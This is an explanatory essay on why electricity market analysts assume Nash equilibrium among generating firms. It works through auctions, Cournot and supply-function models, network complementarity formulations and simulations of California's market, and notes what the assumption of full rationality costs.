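# Nash Equilibrium in Electricity Market Analysis: Why It Is the Standard and What Its Rationality Assumption Costs

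## How wholesale electricity is sold and what Nash equilibrium assumes

In a wholesale electricity market, the owners of power plants sell electricity to the utilities and other companies that supply homes and businesses. For most of the twentieth century there was little such trade, because a single regulated or state-owned monopoly typically generated the power, delivered it and billed for it. From around 1990, many governments broke up these monopolies and let generating firms compete. Often only a few large firms compete, however, and each firm's earnings depend on what the others do. Economists and engineers therefore use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, to forecast prices, judge mergers and value new power lines.

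Most analyses of electricity markets assume that firms play a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's action is a best response to the others', meaning that no firm could earn more by changing its own action alone. As Yi and Wei note in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), this presumes that every firm is fully rational and can compute mutually consistent best responses. Real firms have limited time, skill and computing power. Whether these limits matter depends a good deal on how the market works.

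### Offers, dispatch and the uniform price

Wholesale electricity markets have unusually explicit rules for setting prices. Holmberg and Newbery describe the standard arrangement in *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions*. Each producer submits an offer curve stating how much it will generate at each price, buyers submit demand curves, and an auctioneer accepts the offers and bids that clear the market. In much of the United States the auctioneer is a non-profit grid operator, and most of these operators run two linked markets, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator. In the day-ahead market, plant owners make offers for each hour of the next day, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets expected demand. The resulting schedule is financially binding. In the real-time market, the operator updates the plan every few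 minutes as the weather changes or plants break down, and firms pay or are paid only for differences from the day-ahead schedule. Offers cover blocks of an hour, fifteen minutes or five minutes, depending on the region.

In both markets, the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted seller receives that price, even those that offered to sell for less. This is called a uniform-price auction. The table below takes a small example from *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) and scales it up to rounder numbers. Consumers need 1,200 megawatt-hours (MWh) in some hour, whatever the price, and four firms can supply them. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour.

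| Firm | Capacity (MWh) | Marginal cost | Sales and profit if all offer at cost (price $20) | Sales and profit if B offers just under $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | $0 | 400, $8,000 | 400, $12,000 |
| B | 600 | $10 | 600, $6,000 | 500, $10,000 |
| C | 300 | $20 | 200, $0 | 300, $3,000 |
| D | 800 | $30 | 0, $0 | 0, $0 |

If every firm offers at its marginal cost, the operator buys everything A and B have and 200 MWh from C, and pays all three $20 per MWh. A uniform price encourages a firm too small to move the price to offer at cost, because asking for more risks losing the sale without raising the price. This is the usual defence of uniform pricing, but it does not apply to B, which is large enough to raise the price. If B asks for just under $30, the operator buys from C first and B sells 100 MWh less, but B now sets the price and earns $10,000 instead of $6,000. Caragiannis and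 colleagues show that uniform-price auctions do not, in general, lead firms to offer at cost.

Much electricity is sold before any such auction. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studies the early Texas market, where generating firms first signed contracts with utilities, then filed a production schedule one day ahead, and finally took part in a balancing auction on the day. In that auction, a firm could submit up to 40 price and quantity steps for each hour, offering to produce more or less than it had planned. Only 2 to 5 percent of the power was traded in the auction.

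Earlier contracts change a firm's incentive to raise the spot price. A firm's contract position is the quantity it has already sold at a fixed price, on which it gains nothing from a higher spot price. Suppose B had a contract position of 500 MWh. Raising its offer would now cost it $1,000, the margin on the 100 MWh it would no longer sell, and it would gain nothing on the rest. B would break even if its contract position were 400 MWh.

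### Why a modest-sized firm can have market power

In the table, B used market power, which is a firm's ability to move the market price profitably away from the competitive level. A firm without market power is a price taker and will sell whenever the price covers its marginal cost. *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Deregulated Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 1999) explains that a firm's market power depends on how much buyers cut their consumption when the price rises and how much rival producers increase their output. In most industries, a firm with a few percent of the market has no meaningful market power, because rivals easily replace whatever it withholds.

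Electricity is different on both counts. Most consumers pay a retail price that does not follow the hourly wholesale price, so they have no reason to cut back in an expensive hour, and many do not know that the hour is expensive. Rival plants have hard capacity limits. If a region has 50,000 megawatts of capacity and demand reaches 49,000 on a hot afternoon, a firm that owns 2,000 megawatts, only 4 percent of the total, is indispensable. Its rivals can supply at most 48,000, so the last 1,000 must come from that firm at whatever price it asks, up to any cap the regulator imposes. On a mild spring night, the same firm has almost no power over the price.

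In most other markets, inventories would limit this. Borenstein and colleagues (1999) treated electricity, unlike gasoline, as too costly to store for inventories to help. FERC now lists storage providers among the regular participants in its markets. They buy when demand is low and sell when prices are high, which is when a withholding firm would least want competition. Where there are many batteries, the argument from storage is weaker, but the arguments from unresponsive demand and capacity limits still apply.

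When a transmission line into a city is full, no more cheap power can reach the city from outside, and the firms with plants inside it compete only with one another to meet the remaining demand. Most American markets therefore set a separate price for each location, which includes the cost of this congestion. *The Competitive Effects of Transmission Capacity in a Deregulated Electricity Industry* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Stoft, 2000) models the California market and finds that at least one firm could have an incentive to cause congestion, and that fairly small investments in transmission could increase competition by a surprisingly large amount.

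Prices can be high even when no one is exercising market power. If every plant is running at full capacity, the price has to rise above all of their marginal costs to balance supply and demand, even if every producer is a price taker. Marginal cost also includes opportunity cost, so a producer in the Pacific Northwest that can get $21 per MWh at home is not exercising market power when it refuses to sell to California for less. Anyone who tests a model of strategic firms against prices has to separate these cases from market power first.

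### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A firm with market power needs to know its residual demand, which is how much it can sell at each price after subtracting what all rival firms offer from total demand. In the table, if A, C and D offer at cost, B can sell its full 600 MWh at $20. Between $20 and $30, its rivals offer 700 MWh, so B can sell 500. Above $30, D also offers its capacity and B sells nothing. Offering at just under $30 is therefore B's best response, the action that earns it the most given what its rivals do.

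Hobbs (2010), in the lecture notes *Market Equilibrium & Gaming Models for Electricity Policy Analysis & Policy Design*, gives the general definition. Write x for a firm's action and π for its profit. The actions marked with a star are a Nash equilibrium if, for every firm i and every action xᵢ open to it,

πᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ\*) ≥ πᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ\*),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other firms. The last column of the table passes this test. B cannot improve on its offer, A and C are selling all they have at nearly $30, and D could sell only at a loss.

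But it is not the only equilibrium. The price also ends up just under $30 if only A or only C raises its offer and the other two firms offer at cost. B would much prefer either of these equilibria, since it would then sell all 600 MWh at the high price and earn $12,000. Suppose A, B and C each expect one of the others to raise its offer. Offering at cost is a best response to that expectation, so all three do it, and the price falls to $20. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, even though no firm miscalculated, because each was wrong about what the others would do.

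### Three ways to model a generating firm

The definition above does not specify what an "action" is, and electricity analysts define it in different ways. Hobbs distinguishes their models by what each firm believes about the rest of the market. A price taker believes that nothing it does will affect the price. In a Cournot game, firms choose quantities at the same time and total output sets the price, so each firm believes that its rivals will sell the same amount whatever it does. In a supply function equilibrium, each firm chooses a schedule of how much it will sell at each price. It believes that its rivals will keep their schedules fixed, though the amounts they sell will change with the price.

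The practical difference lies in how steep each firm thinks its residual demand is. Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt, in *Cournot versus Supply Functions*, write the best-response condition for both kinds of strategic firm. When all contracts are for fixed quantities, it comes to

p − cᵢ = (qᵢ − Fᵢ) / Rᵢ.

Here p is the price, cᵢ is the firm's marginal cost, qᵢ is its output, Fᵢ is its contract position, and Rᵢ is the number of megawatt-hours of sales it loses when the price rises by a dollar. For a Cournot firm, Rᵢ includes only the fall in consumers' demand. For a firm that bids a supply function, Rᵢ also includes the extra output that rivals supply at the higher price. For a price taker, Rᵢ is effectively infinite, so price equals marginal cost.

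Suppose a firm sells 1,000 MWh beyond its contracts in a market where each $1 increase in price cuts consumption by 20 MWh and increases rivals' output by 80 MWh. A Cournot firm ignores its rivals' response, so this output maximizes its profit only if the price is $50 above its marginal cost. If the firm accounts for its rivals' supply schedules, the markup is only $10. Because consumers respond so little to price, Cournot models are very sensitive to the assumed size of that response, and Willems and colleagues note that these models often predict prices above those observed.

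Supply functions look more like what firms actually submit, but models that use them can have many equilibria. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, the paper on which most of this work builds, found an enormous number of equilibria when firms know demand with certainty. Uncertain demand narrows the range because one schedule must serve for many levels of demand, but applied models typically still have a range of equilibria, with prices between the Cournot and competitive levels. Two analysts can therefore assume equally rational firms, both compute a Nash equilibrium, and publish quite different prices.

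### The parts of full rationality

Full rationality is the assumption that each firm finds its exact best response and holds correct beliefs about its rivals' actions. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) observe that players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows its own payoffs, maximises them given its beliefs, and knows what the others have chosen.

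To know its payoffs, a generating firm needs a clear objective and must know what each plant costs to run. To maximise them, it must find the exact most profitable offer for every hour, across a fleet of plants with start-up costs and maintenance schedules. To have correct beliefs, it must foresee what rivals will offer, and Yi and Wei point out that it must also forecast demand and network congestion. A large trading desk may manage the optimisation, but more computing power won't make its beliefs correct if rivals behave unpredictably or expect something else. Some alternatives to Nash equilibrium, such as level-k reasoning, still assume an exact best response and drop only the assumption of correct beliefs.

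Aumann and Brandenburger also show that, contrary to a common claim, Nash equilibrium does not require common knowledge in their simple case. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The conditions are stricter when players are unsure of one another's actions, as firms in a sealed auction usually are, and the equilibrium is in their conjectures about those actions. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, rationality and conjecture. With three or more, the result also requires that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, and that their conjectures are common knowledge. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so firms may reach an equilibrium by accident, or perhaps by learning, with little of this knowledge.

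### What else a Nash-Cournot model assumes

A Nash-Cournot model predicts prices and output from the Nash equilibrium of a Cournot game, and it makes other assumptions besides rationality. It assumes that firms choose quantities, although they submit schedules. It usually treats each hour as a game that firms play once, but the same firms meet every day. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak warn that this repetition, together with similar plants and costs, gives firms a chance to collude without an agreement. The model also assumes that each firm maximises expected profit with no aversion to risk, whereas a cautious firm might give up some profit for a steadier income. The analyst must also know the firms' costs and contract positions, and the contract positions are often secret.

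Leaving out contracts or ignoring the slope of rivals' schedules makes the predicted price too high, while leaving out tacit collusion makes it too low. So when prices turn out lower than a Nash-Cournot model predicted, unsophisticated firms are one of several possible explanations, and not the first to consider.

Predictions also depend on how a model treats the transmission network. In *Network-constrained Cournot models of liberalized electricity markets*, Neuhoff and colleagues (2005) compare three research groups' models of the power market of northwest Europe, all built from the same data. The results coincided when the models assumed price-taking firms, but predicted prices differed significantly when they assumed Cournot firms. The Cournot prices depended on whether generation and transmission decisions were simultaneous or sequential, and on whether generators expected their own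 output to affect transmission prices and the supply of small producers. One could treat these expectations as a detail of market design, or one could say that a firm that overlooks its effect on transmission prices is less than fully rational. The boundary between rationality and the rest of the model therefore depends partly on how one classifies such assumptions.

### Three costs of assuming full rationality

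The most obvious problem is that prices or particular firms' output may differ from the equilibrium prediction. These errors may be harmless if they are small or cancel out across firms.

Assuming Nash equilibrium can also lead to wrong policy advice. In a standard model, a merger that saves no production costs is assessed by its effect on market power, so it tends to look harmful. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated mergers in Texas with a model in which firms differ in strategic skill. When a large, skilled firm took over the bidding of a small, unskilled one, efficiency rose even though the market became more concentrated, but efficiency fell when the large firm took over a medium-sized one. An analyst who assumes that all firms are equally skilled cannot tell these cases apart.

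A Nash model can represent waste only when it profits the firm that causes it. In the table, B's high offer replaces 100 MWh of its own $10 power with C's $20 power, which costs society $1,000 but earns B more. Hortaçsu and Puller, in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, found that several smaller Texas firms submitted offer schedules much steeper than the ones that would have earned them the most. In the later study, such firms set their offers so high that their low-cost plants often stood idle while the grid operator used more expensive ones. Both the firms and everyone who had to pay for the more expensive power lost money. An analyst who assumed best responses would have attributed the whole loss to market power or unmeasured costs.

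An analyst cannot correct for all this by always adjusting the Nash result in the same direction. Yi and Wei model competition between a private generator and a public one that aims for social welfare, where both reason only to a limited depth. In their model, welfare can be higher than, equal to or lower than at the Nash equilibrium, depending on the limits of the transmission network.

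## How a Nash-Cournot model of a power market is built and solved

A Nash-Cournot model combines a description of the market (its plants, consumers, contracts and power lines) with an assumption about how the large firms behave. Hobbs sets out the general procedure in the lecture notes. The analyst writes down each participant's profit-maximising problem, derives the conditions that a solution must satisfy, and adds the requirement that supply equals demand. The analyst then checks whether a solution exists and is unique, enters the data, and solves the model.

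The analyst imposes one part of full rationality, exact best responses, when writing each firm's conditions. Solving all the conditions together imposes the other part, correct beliefs, because each firm then responds to what its rivals actually produce rather than to a guess.

### Two firms and a demand curve

Suppose the price in dollars per MWh is p = 100 − 2Q, where Q is total output in gigawatts (GW), and two firms can each generate as much as they like at $40 per MWh. Running 1 GW for an hour produces 1,000 MWh. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's hourly profit in thousands of dollars is

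π₁ = (100 − 2q₁ − 2q₂ − 40) q₁.

When firm 1 adds a little output, it receives the price on the extra amount but pushes down the price of everything else it sells. Its marginal revenue, the net gain in revenue per extra unit, is therefore 100 − 4q₁ − 2q₂, which is less than the price. Profit is highest where marginal revenue equals marginal cost, and this is the firm's first-order condition:

100 − 4q₁ − 2q₂ = 40, which gives q₁ = 15 − q₂/2.

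Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 10 GW. The price is then $60, and each firm earns $200,000 an hour. If firm 1 alone moved to 9 GW or 11 GW, it would earn $198,000. A firm that misses its best output by a tenth loses only 1 percent of its profit, so it has little reason to notice the mistake.

Price-taking firms would expand total output to 30 GW, at which point the price would fall to $40 per MWh. Under Cournot competition, consumers go without 10 GW that they valued at between $40 and $60 per MWh. On average, they valued that power at $10 per MWh more than it costs to make, so the welfare loss is $100,000 an hour. Consumers also pay $20 more for each MWh they still buy, but that $400,000 an hour goes to the firms, so economists count it as a transfer.

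A computer can find the same equilibrium by calculating each firm's best response in turn. If firm 1 starts at 15 GW, firm 2's best response is 7.5 GW, firm 1 then responds with 11.25 GW, and firm 2 with 9.375 GW. Each response halves the distance to the equilibrium of 10 GW. Hobbs applies this procedure to a similar pair of firms whose equilibrium output is 40 MW each, and reaches 40.0005 MW from a first guess of 70 MW in eight iterations. The procedure is only a calculation method, and real firms may or may not adjust this way.

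### Forward contracts and small producers

If each firm has already sold 6 GW at a fixed price, a fall in the spot price does not reduce its revenue from those 6 GW, so its marginal revenue is p − 2(q − 6) instead of p − 2q, where q is its own output. Its best response rises to 18 GW minus half the rival's output. Each firm produces 12 GW, the price is $52, and the welfare loss falls to $36,000 an hour. An analyst who left out the contracts would predict a price $8 too high. If each firm has sold F GW forward, it produces 10 + F/3 GW, so the price would fall to the competitive level of $40 if both had sold 15 GW forward.

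The example treats contracts as given, but firms have a strategic reason to sign them. If only firm 1 sells 6 GW forward, it produces 14 GW, firm 2 cuts its output to 8 GW, and the price is $56. Provided the contract price was also $56, firm 1 earns $224,000 an hour, more than it would without the contract. If both firms do the same, each earns only $144,000 an hour. Hobbs lists two-stage models in which firms choose contracts first and then output, but these are much harder to solve, and many applied models take contract positions as data.

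Real markets also contain many small producers, which analysts usually treat as a competitive fringe of price takers. The strategic firms take one another's output as fixed but expect the fringe to respond to the price. Suppose the fringe offers 0.5 GW for every dollar by which the price exceeds $40. The two large firms, without contracts, still produce 10 GW each, the fringe adds 5 GW, and the price is $50 instead of $60. Raising the price by a dollar now reduces the large firms' sales by 1 GW, twice as much as before.

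Modellers usually assign firms to the fringe by size, but the choice is a judgement about how those firms behave. The model allows only firms that optimise against their rivals and firms that offer power at cost. The smaller Texas firms did neither, since they offered power from their low-cost plants at prices too high for the market to accept.

### Complementarity conditions

Suppose that firm 2 can produce at most 8 GW. Firm 1's best response is then 11 GW, and the price is $62 per MWh. Firm 2's marginal revenue at 8 GW is $46, above its marginal cost of $40, so it would expand if it could. Its first-order condition no longer holds as an equation, so the model needs a rule that also covers firms at their capacity limit. Either a firm has spare capacity and its marginal revenue equals its marginal cost, or its capacity is full and has a scarcity value equal to the gap between the two, here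 $6 per MWh.

Mathematicians call an either-or rule of this kind a complementarity condition. They write 0 ≤ x ⊥ y ≥ 0 to mean that neither x nor y is negative and at least one of them is zero. Let b be the slope of the demand curve (2 in the example), Kᵢ the firm's capacity and μᵢ the scarcity value of that capacity. With cᵢ for marginal cost and Fᵢ for the contract position, as before, firm i's conditions are

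0 ≤ qᵢ ⊥ cᵢ + μᵢ − [p − b(qᵢ − Fᵢ)] ≥ 0,

0 ≤ μᵢ ⊥ Kᵢ − qᵢ ≥ 0.

The square bracket in the upper line is marginal revenue. If a firm produces anything, its marginal revenue must equal its marginal cost plus the scarcity value of its capacity. If it produces nothing, its marginal revenue may be below its marginal cost. This would be the case for a third firm with a cost of $70 in the original example, where the price is $60. The lower line means that capacity has a scarcity value only when the firm uses all of it.

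Each condition allows two cases, so a model with 100 of them has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Lemke's algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, moves from one candidate combination to a neighbouring one until every condition holds. For curved demand or cost functions, a solver such as PATH repeatedly solves linear approximations.

Some Cournot models can also be solved as a single optimization problem, a shortcut Hobbs credits to Hashimoto (1985). In the two-firm example, a planner who chooses outputs to maximize the area under the demand curve minus production costs arrives at the competitive 30 GW. Subtracting (b/2)(q₁² + q₂²) from that objective changes the solution to the Cournot 20 GW. An analyst who already has a competitive model can therefore turn it into a Cournot model by adding a term, although Hobbs warns that many equilibrium problems have no equivalent optimization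 problem.

First-order conditions also require choices that vary smoothly. Starting a power plant is a yes-or-no decision, so these models usually leave out start-up costs and minimum running levels.

*Nash-Cournot Equilibria in Electric Power Markets with Piecewise Linear Demand Functions* shows that a price cap can leave a model with several solutions that give the firms different profits, and that the kinks in the demand curve can make Lemke's algorithm fail. In the two-firm example, if the price is capped at $50, where consumers would buy 25 GW, any split of the 25 GW that gives each firm at least 5 GW is a Nash equilibrium. Producing less cannot raise the price above the cap, and producing more lowers it too much to be worthwhile. Depending on the split, a firm could earn anywhere from $50,000 to $200,000 an hour. As in the earlier auction example, firms that expect different equilibria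 can end up at none of them. If each expects the other to produce only 5 GW, both produce 20 GW and the price drops to $20, half their cost.

### Adding the transmission network

Electricity divides among all the paths between generator and customer, and the seller cannot choose its route. *Game Theory Models in PLEXOS* (Blake, 2003) gives the example of three locations joined in a triangle by identical lines. If a generator at location 3 sends 10 MW to a customer at location 1, 6.67 MW take the direct line and 3.33 MW go through location 2. In the usual approximation, these shares are constant and flows add up, so the limit on each line becomes a linear inequality in the amounts that firms put in and customers take out.

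This allowed Hobbs (2001), in *Linear complementarity models of Nash-Cournot competition in bilateral and POOLCO power markets*, to place Cournot firms on a network and still solve the model. Each producer chooses how much to generate at each location and how much to sell at each, and pays the grid operator a transmission fee that depends on the two locations. A producer that sells somewhere must have marginal revenue there, less the fee, equal to its marginal cost of supply. The grid operator allocates the lines to the users who value them most. If line k can carry Tₖ, has a flow of tₖ and a congestion charge of λₖ, its condition is

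0 ≤ λₖ ⊥ Tₖ − tₖ ≥ 0,

so users pay a congestion charge only for a line that is full. A real line needs one such condition for each direction. Collecting the conditions for every producer and line, and requiring that power balance at every location, gives a linear complementarity problem with a unique solution that standard algorithms find quickly.

Hobbs built two versions of the model. The first has no arbitragers, who are traders that buy power where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. Producers can therefore charge different markups in different places, and prices can differ by more or less than the cost of transmission. In the second, competing arbitragers trade until prices differ only by transmission fees. Prices are then the same as in a POOLCO, a centralised pool in which the grid operator buys all the power and resells it.

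The lecture notes contain a small example with arbitragers. Two locations share a 50 MW line, and the price in each is 100 − 0.1d, where d is local consumption in MW. Firm A generates at location 1 for $20 per MWh, and firm B generates at location 2 at no cost. The Cournot prices are $45 and $35, and the $10 difference equals the fee for moving a MWh from location 2 to location 1. If both firms were price takers, the prices would be $20 and zero. The line is full in both cases. Without arbitragers, the Cournot prices are $43.75 and $36.25, a gap of $7.50, although the fee is $11.25. A trader could profit by buying at location 1, reselling at location 2 and collecting the fee for relieving the line, but this version of the model has no traders.

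The problem stays linear because each producer takes the transmission fees as given and ignores its own effect on them. A firm that anticipated this effect would have to solve the grid operator's problem as part of its own. Blake explains that the combined problem may have several local optima and that models containing it are not solvable for large networks. Hobbs adds that there may be no equilibrium in which each firm chooses a definite quantity. Modelers therefore assume that firms are somewhat naive, because they could not otherwise compute what the firms would do.

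The simplification allows models of realistic size. FERC staff modeled the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States and part of Canada, with 829 firms, 2,725 plants and 814 transmission limits. They treated the 68 firms with more than 1,000 MW as Cournot players and the rest as fringe. In a merger example that Hobbs reports, the price was $22.17 under competition, $22.85 under Cournot and $22.86 after two firms merged. The merged firm earned slightly less than the two had earned separately. This is a familiar result in Cournot models, because rivals produce more when the merged firm cuts its output.

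### A simulation of California before its market opened

*An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 1999) simulated California's wholesale market, which opened in 1998, as a one-period Cournot game with a competitive fringe. The simulation used plant costs and demand forecasts because there were no market prices to study yet.

Most of the work went into the data, which they describe in the *Supplemental Materials* (1999). They estimated the marginal cost of each fuel-burning plant by multiplying the fuel it burned per MWh by a forecast fuel price and adding variable operating and maintenance costs. They reduced each plant's capacity by its average rate of unplanned outages, but not for maintenance, because a strategic firm can choose when to shut a plant for repairs. The two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison,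 each had about 13.5 GW, nearly all of it costing less than $30 per MWh to run. They estimated demand by scaling up the hourly pattern of 1995 to match forecasts for 2001. Transmission lines limited imports, for example to 4,880 MW from the Northwest into northern California. Some of the data were rough, and data sets disagreed a good deal about the plants in some regions.

Hydropower needed separate treatment because a reservoir's water is limited, and each MWh generated now leaves one less for later. A profit-maximising owner would spread the water so that marginal revenue was the same in every hour. Borenstein and Bushnell approximated this with "peak-shaving", which assigns the most water to the hours of highest demand, within the limits on river flow. Peak-shaving can differ from the profit-maximising schedule when the owner has market power, since a strategic owner may want to hold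 water back from the peak.

They then searched over a grid of possible outputs until the calculation converged to an equilibrium, and repeated this for six levels of demand in each of four months. They also varied the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Each cell in the table gives the competitive price, then the Cournot price, in dollars per MWh.

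| Hour | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.4 | Elasticity 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, peak | 30.44 / 419.95 | 34.74 / 58.17 | 44.00 / 45.97 |
| June, 150th-highest demand | 26.18 / 27.45 | 27.30 / 31.55 | 29.75 / 33.85 |
| June, 450th-highest demand | 24.41 / 25.42 | 25.43 / 27.00 | 27.46 / 28.17 |
| September, peak | 124.88 / 4,829.20 | 68.62 / 89.60 | 59.77 / 60.55 |
| September, 150th-highest demand | 33.93 / 932.17 | 43.44 / 63.08 | 48.80 / 50.72 |
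| December, 150th-highest demand | 28.73 / 150.88 | 30.25 / 51.58 | 36.14 / 41.91 |

With an elasticity of 0.1, the Cournot price in June's peak hour is almost fourteen times the competitive price. In the hour with the 150th-highest demand that month, the two prices differ by $1.27. Even a perfectly rational firm has little effect on the price when demand is low, so comparing Cournot prices with real prices in those hours would reveal almost nothing about whether firms are good strategists.

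The larger numbers follow from the first-order condition. If no fringe producer can expand, the condition for a Cournot firm without contracts comes to

(p − cᵢ)/p = sᵢ/ε,

where sᵢ is the firm's share of the market and ε is the elasticity of demand. The left side cannot exceed 1 if costs are positive. With an elasticity of 0.1, no firm with more than a tenth of the market can satisfy the condition, so a large firm keeps withholding power until its share falls below a tenth, however high that drives the price. With an elasticity of 1.0, a firm with a fifth of the market wants a markup of only 20 percent of the price.

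The $4,829 price depends on the assumption that consumers respond to a 1 percent price increase in the same way at $4,000 as at $40, so nobody should read it as a forecast. When Borenstein and Bushnell instead used a straight-line demand curve, on which consumers become more responsive as the price rises, September's peak price fell to $178.12 and June's to $126.11. Firms are equally rational in both versions, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about how consumers would behave at prices they had never faced.

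Water supply also strongly affected market power, which was greatest in the autumn and early winter, when hydroelectric output is lowest relative to demand. In December's 150th-highest demand hour, replacing average water supplies with the plentiful ones of 1995–96 cut the Cournot price from $150.88 to $54.93. In the 1998 working-paper version, Borenstein and Bushnell concluded that hydropower and the elasticity of demand affected prices more than the largest producers' proposed sales of power plants.

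The later tables support this only in part. In a "partial" sale, three new firms took over half of Pacific Gas and Electric's gas-fired plants and all of Southern California Edison's. With an elasticity of 0.1, this sale lowered June's peak price from $419.95 to $64.19, a slightly smaller drop than raising the elasticity to 0.4 produced. But a "full" sale, which followed the deals companies had announced by 1998, lowered the price to $32.07, close to the competitive price. In September's peak hour, even the full sale left the price at $186.13, about twice the $89.60 produced by the higher elasticity alone.

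### Commercial software and recent network models

Analysts no longer have to program such a model themselves. The commercial power market simulator PLEXOS has included Cournot models since about 2003, when Blake described how it adapted Hobbs's two versions. *Nash-Cournot Competition*, a help page from PLEXOS's current developer, Energy Exemplar, recommends the Cournot option mainly for studying mergers and the benefits of new plants or lines, though users can also forecast prices with it.

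The user starts with an ordinary competitive simulation and enters an elasticity. For each period, the program draws a demand curve through the competitive price and quantity. The user then marks which companies are strategic, and the program treats generators without a company as fringe. The user can enter details of the firms' contracts or, if these are unavailable, set a company's "Strategic" value to 30 percent so that the program treats 70 percent of its competitive output as already sold. To compare two scenarios, the user has to save the demand curves from the first and reuse them in the second. Otherwise the program redraws the curves, and part of the difference in prices will come from the redrawn curves.

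Energy Exemplar also advises users to adjust the elasticity until the model matches historical prices, and to rescale demand to match historical quantities. This is a sensible way to produce a forecast, but the tuned model can no longer be used to test whether firms are rational, because the adjusted elasticity compensates for the model's other errors. In the example where two firms had each sold 6 GW forward, the price was $52. An analyst who doesn't know about the contracts can reproduce that price by making consumers two-thirds more responsive than they are. When the contracts expire, the price rises to $60, but the tuned model still predicts $52. If the price had been low because the firms were poor strategists, the same adjustment would have hidden that too.

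Researchers are still working on how to model the interaction between firms and the grid operator. *Equilibria in Network Constrained Markets with System Operator* (2025) treats the operator as a player that moves at the same time as the Cournot firms, instead of clearing the market after they have chosen. The model has an equilibrium under standard assumptions about demand and cost. In some cases it also has a potential function, a single function whose maximum is the equilibrium, which is similar to Hashimoto's shortcut. In those cases the equilibrium is essentially unique and easy to compute. The paper tests the model on data from Italy's day-ahead market.

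Brotcorne, Guillot and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints*, instead let firms anticipate the operator's response. Their firms bid prices, so this is not a Cournot model, but the tools are the same. The operator chooses the cheapest output given the bids, energy losses on the lines and a limit on emissions. Brotcorne and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each set of bids leads to only one choice of output, which lets them write the game as a complementarity problem. They then search a grid to find equilibria under different pollution rules. When firms anticipate the operator, an offer that satisfies the first-order conditions needs careful checking, because it may beat only similar offers.

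Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, apply Cournot reasoning to a much smaller market, a local platform on which households with solar panels and batteries trade power. Because the platform pays sellers less when they export more in total, a household with a large battery gains by holding some power back in the evening. The game is hard to solve through first-order conditions because each household's choices depend on a private history of charging and discharging. They therefore train a neural network to make each household's decisions, then measure how much any one household could gain by changing its behaviour alone. This gain was consistently very small, so the result is approximately a Nash equilibrium. Strategic behaviour raised the community's cost of trading with the outside grid by about 6 percent compared with price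 taking, and most of the increase disappeared when three owners shared the storage instead of one.

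## Why analysts assume Nash equilibrium, and how far each reason holds

Analysts give six main reasons for assuming that generating firms play a Nash equilibrium. Most support only the weaker claim that large firms want profit and know they can move the price.

### Incentives that concentration measures miss

Regulators have traditionally judged market power by market concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Knittel (1999), in *Market Power in Electricity Markets*, argue that such measures are a poor guide to market power in electricity and propose simulating the market from data on individual plants instead.

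The HHI leaves out how consumers respond to price and whether rivals can expand output. *Electricity markets analysis and design* (Vasin and Vasina, 2007) shows how much this matters by comparing markets with the same HHI. To put their comparison in dollars, suppose that power costs $40 per MWh to make, that consumers would buy 10,000 MWh at that price, and that they buy 50 MWh less for every dollar above it. With ten equal Cournot firms, the price would be $58. If instead one large firm made 31.6 percent of sales and the rest came from many tiny price takers already running at full capacity, the HHI would still be 1,000, but the price would be $88. *Market Power Analysis of the Electricity Generation Sector* (Hieronymus, Henderson and Berry, 2002) reports that the American merger guidelines of the time treated a merger that left the HHI below 1,000 as unlikely to harm competition.

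Vasin and Vasina also reject the common rule that a market is competitive enough if no firm has more than 20 percent of it. In the example, five equal firms would charge $73, and it takes nine to keep the price within 50 percent of cost. Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models?*, cite evidence that concentration may even be negatively correlated with market power in restructured electricity markets. This could happen when a large firm withholds output, which reduces its own share of sales, so an index based on sales falls while the price rises.

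The dollar figures above assume Cournot behaviour, so they can't be evidence for it, but the objection to the HHI doesn't depend on them. A firm whose customers don't respond to price and whose rivals are at full capacity has a reason to raise its offer, whether or not those rivals play best responses. An analyst can measure that incentive using only the firm's residual demand, which can be calculated from the rivals' actual offers. The HHI's failings are therefore a good reason to model incentives, but a weak reason to assume that every firm responds to them perfectly.

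### A benchmark for market rules

Market designers want to know what behaviour a set of rules encourages. Puiu and Hauser (2022), in *A fundamental Game Theoretic model and approximate global Nash Equilibria computation*, describe how auction designers treat the rules as a game and check whether its outcome has the properties they want. If honest offers are not an equilibrium, at least one firm can gain by making a dishonest one, and the designer should expect a firm to discover this. Puiu and Hauser apply this reasoning to the day-ahead auction of Central Western Europe, where researchers and practitioners usually assume that producers offer power at cost. They find nothing in the auction's rules that gives producers a reason to do so.

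This is a sound way to reject a design, and it assumes much less than full rationality, because an outcome is unstable if even one firm can find a profitable change. It is harder to predict where the market will go instead, because every firm must then find its best response and all their expectations must agree.

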